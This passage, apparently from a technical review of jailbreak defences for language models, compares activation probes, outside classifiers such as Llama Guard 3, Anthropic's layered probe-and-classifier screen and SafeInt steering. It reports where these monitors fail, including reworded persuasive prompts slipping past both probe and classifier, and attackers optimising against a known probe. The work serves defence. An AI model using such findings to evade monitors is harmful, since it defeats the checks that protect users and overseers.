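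Zhao and colleagues reported that the harm signal survives jailbreaks, and Mishra and colleagues reproduced this result when they set the probe's threshold using ordinary harmless prompts. At that threshold, their best-trained linear probe flagged 79% of the jailbreak-style harmful prompts that the models answered. It also flagged 35% of the reworded harmless prompts, while the models refused 4.5% of them. A monitor can therefore have a high catch rate because it tends to flag unusual wording, whether or not the request is harmful.

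The monitors had an advantage in one case, when the researchers set the threshold using only harmless prompts with violent-sounding words. Several probes then caught about 50 percentage points more of the harmful prompts than refusal did. A classifier that used another model's summary of the text gained only 3 points from the same training examples, so the activations contained extra information. But at that threshold, a linear probe at the end of the instruction also flagged 59% of the harmless jailbreak-style prompts, because it had learned to ignore alarming words and treat jailbreak framing as a sign of harm.

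The outside classifiers did better overall but also missed harmful prompts. Llama Guard 3 caught only 19% of the harmful prompts that the models answered. Of the 750 persuasive ones, 411 got past both Latent Guard and Llama Guard 3 and were answered by Gemma 3 12B. For Qwen3 8B, the number was 568. Llama Guard 3 comes from neither model's family, so using a classifier from a different family didn't prevent these shared failures. Part of the problem was Llama Guard 3's threshold for flagging prompts. Persuasive wording hardly changed how it ranked them, but it flagged only 11% of the persuasive requests whose plain versions it had flagged.

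Jev caught 52% of the harmful prompts that the models answered, which shows that much of the harm was detectable from the text. Its developer, TypeSafe, hasn't published its size or training data, so its success can't be attributed to descent from a particular model. But when the requests it had caught in plain form were reworded persuasively, it missed 46% of them.

The test is stronger evidence against simple monitors than against the view that models recognize harm, because a model could represent disguised harm at tokens or in combinations that these monitors didn't cover. But Latent Guard as published won't give developers an independent check on a model's refusals.

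### Why production probes do better

Anthropic's probe performed much better than these monitors, although it also computes a simple weighted sum of activations. It uses every layer, and Cunningham and colleagues found that using fewer layers let more attacks through. Its training data included disguised requests. It also keeps running while the model generates its answer, so it can detect harm in the answer that was hard to detect in the prompt.

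Scoring an answer as it appears creates a training problem, because the label applies to the whole exchange. An answer that ends with dangerous instructions may begin with harmless background, and the probe shouldn't learn to flag the background. Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's score over 16 tokens and give each position $t$ the weight

$$w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{t'}e^{\bar z_{t'}}},$$

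where $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score and higher means more harmful. If three positions score 0, 0 and 3, their weights are about 4.5%, 4.5% and 91%. Training then concentrates on the place where the probe is most confident of harm. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting heavily penalizes a single confident false alarm.

The attackers also had different access to the defenses. The attack programs used by Alotaibi and Ahmed, and by Zhang and colleagues in their tests of activation detectors, could check each prompt against the probe. The people who attacked Anthropic's system saw only whether it blocked them. A probe may work well while its parameters stay secret but fail quickly if they leak, or if an attacker can build a close enough copy of the guarded model.

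Anthropic's final system also uses both the probe and the second classifier to decide whether to block an exchange. If the probe's score is suspicious, the system sends the exchange to the classifier and combines their scores, weighting the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%.

Another safeguard corrects the model's activations. *SafeInt* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a small adjustment at one layer that moves the activations of jailbreaks towards those of plain harmful requests, which the model already refuses. The jailbreak examples used in training were all machine-optimized strings, but the adjustment also worked on other kinds. On Vicuna 7B, it cut the success rate from 30% to 4% for requests translated into other languages, and from 84% to 8% for one automated rewriting attack.

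Each rate comes from only 50 requests, and Vicuna dates from 2023. The harmless training examples were ordinary instructions without jailbreak wording, so the adjustment may have learned to treat all such wording as harmful. Wu and colleagues checked that the models still answered ordinary questions well, but that check wouldn't reveal this problem.

### Choosing safeguards without knowing the cause

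Whichever explanation is right, developers should include harmless requests in every disguise they train or test on. If coverage is the problem, these examples teach the model to judge the request instead of the format. If the representation is at fault, the model will keep refusing or answering harmful and harmless requests alike, which reveals the flaw. If the readout is at fault, training on these examples teaches it which signals to use. These prompts are also better than ordinary traffic for setting a monitor's threshold, because ordinary traffic doesn't reveal most of the false alarms.

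Another safe choice is to check the answer together with the prompt and stop it partway if necessary. The attacker has to be able to understand the answer, which limits how well a disguise can hide its content. A separate classifier is also less affected by the pressure to continue an answer once it has begun, so it helps with competing objectives and shallow alignment as well as flawed representations. Developers should attack the combined safeguards, because testing them separately can overstate protection and understate over-refusal.

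The value of other measures depends on what causes jailbreaks. Training the model to refuse each new disguise works best if it already represents disguised harm distinctly or can learn to do so from that training. Consistency training depends on the model already refusing the plain request. HARC's penalties on the harmfulness and refusal signals are most useful if those signals capture the harm in new disguises, which they didn't do well for code. Training that rearranges representations is more difficult, so it is worth doing mainly if training on ordinary examples doesn't fix the flaw.

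Paying for another developer's classifier makes the most sense if the weaknesses are in how models represent context and differ between model families. If narrow safety training is the cause, a classifier from the same family trained on broader data should work about as well. If all large models share the weakness, neither classifier will help much, and the developer would do better to add a safeguard that uses a different kind of input.

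A developer who uses a probe as the first screen assumes that the guarded model represents the harm somewhere the probe can detect it. In Anthropic's system, about 94.5% of traffic never reaches the second classifier, so an attack that the probe doesn't flag avoids both. The developer could measure this risk by sending a random sample of the unflagged traffic, along with known attacks, to the second classifier and counting what the probe missed.
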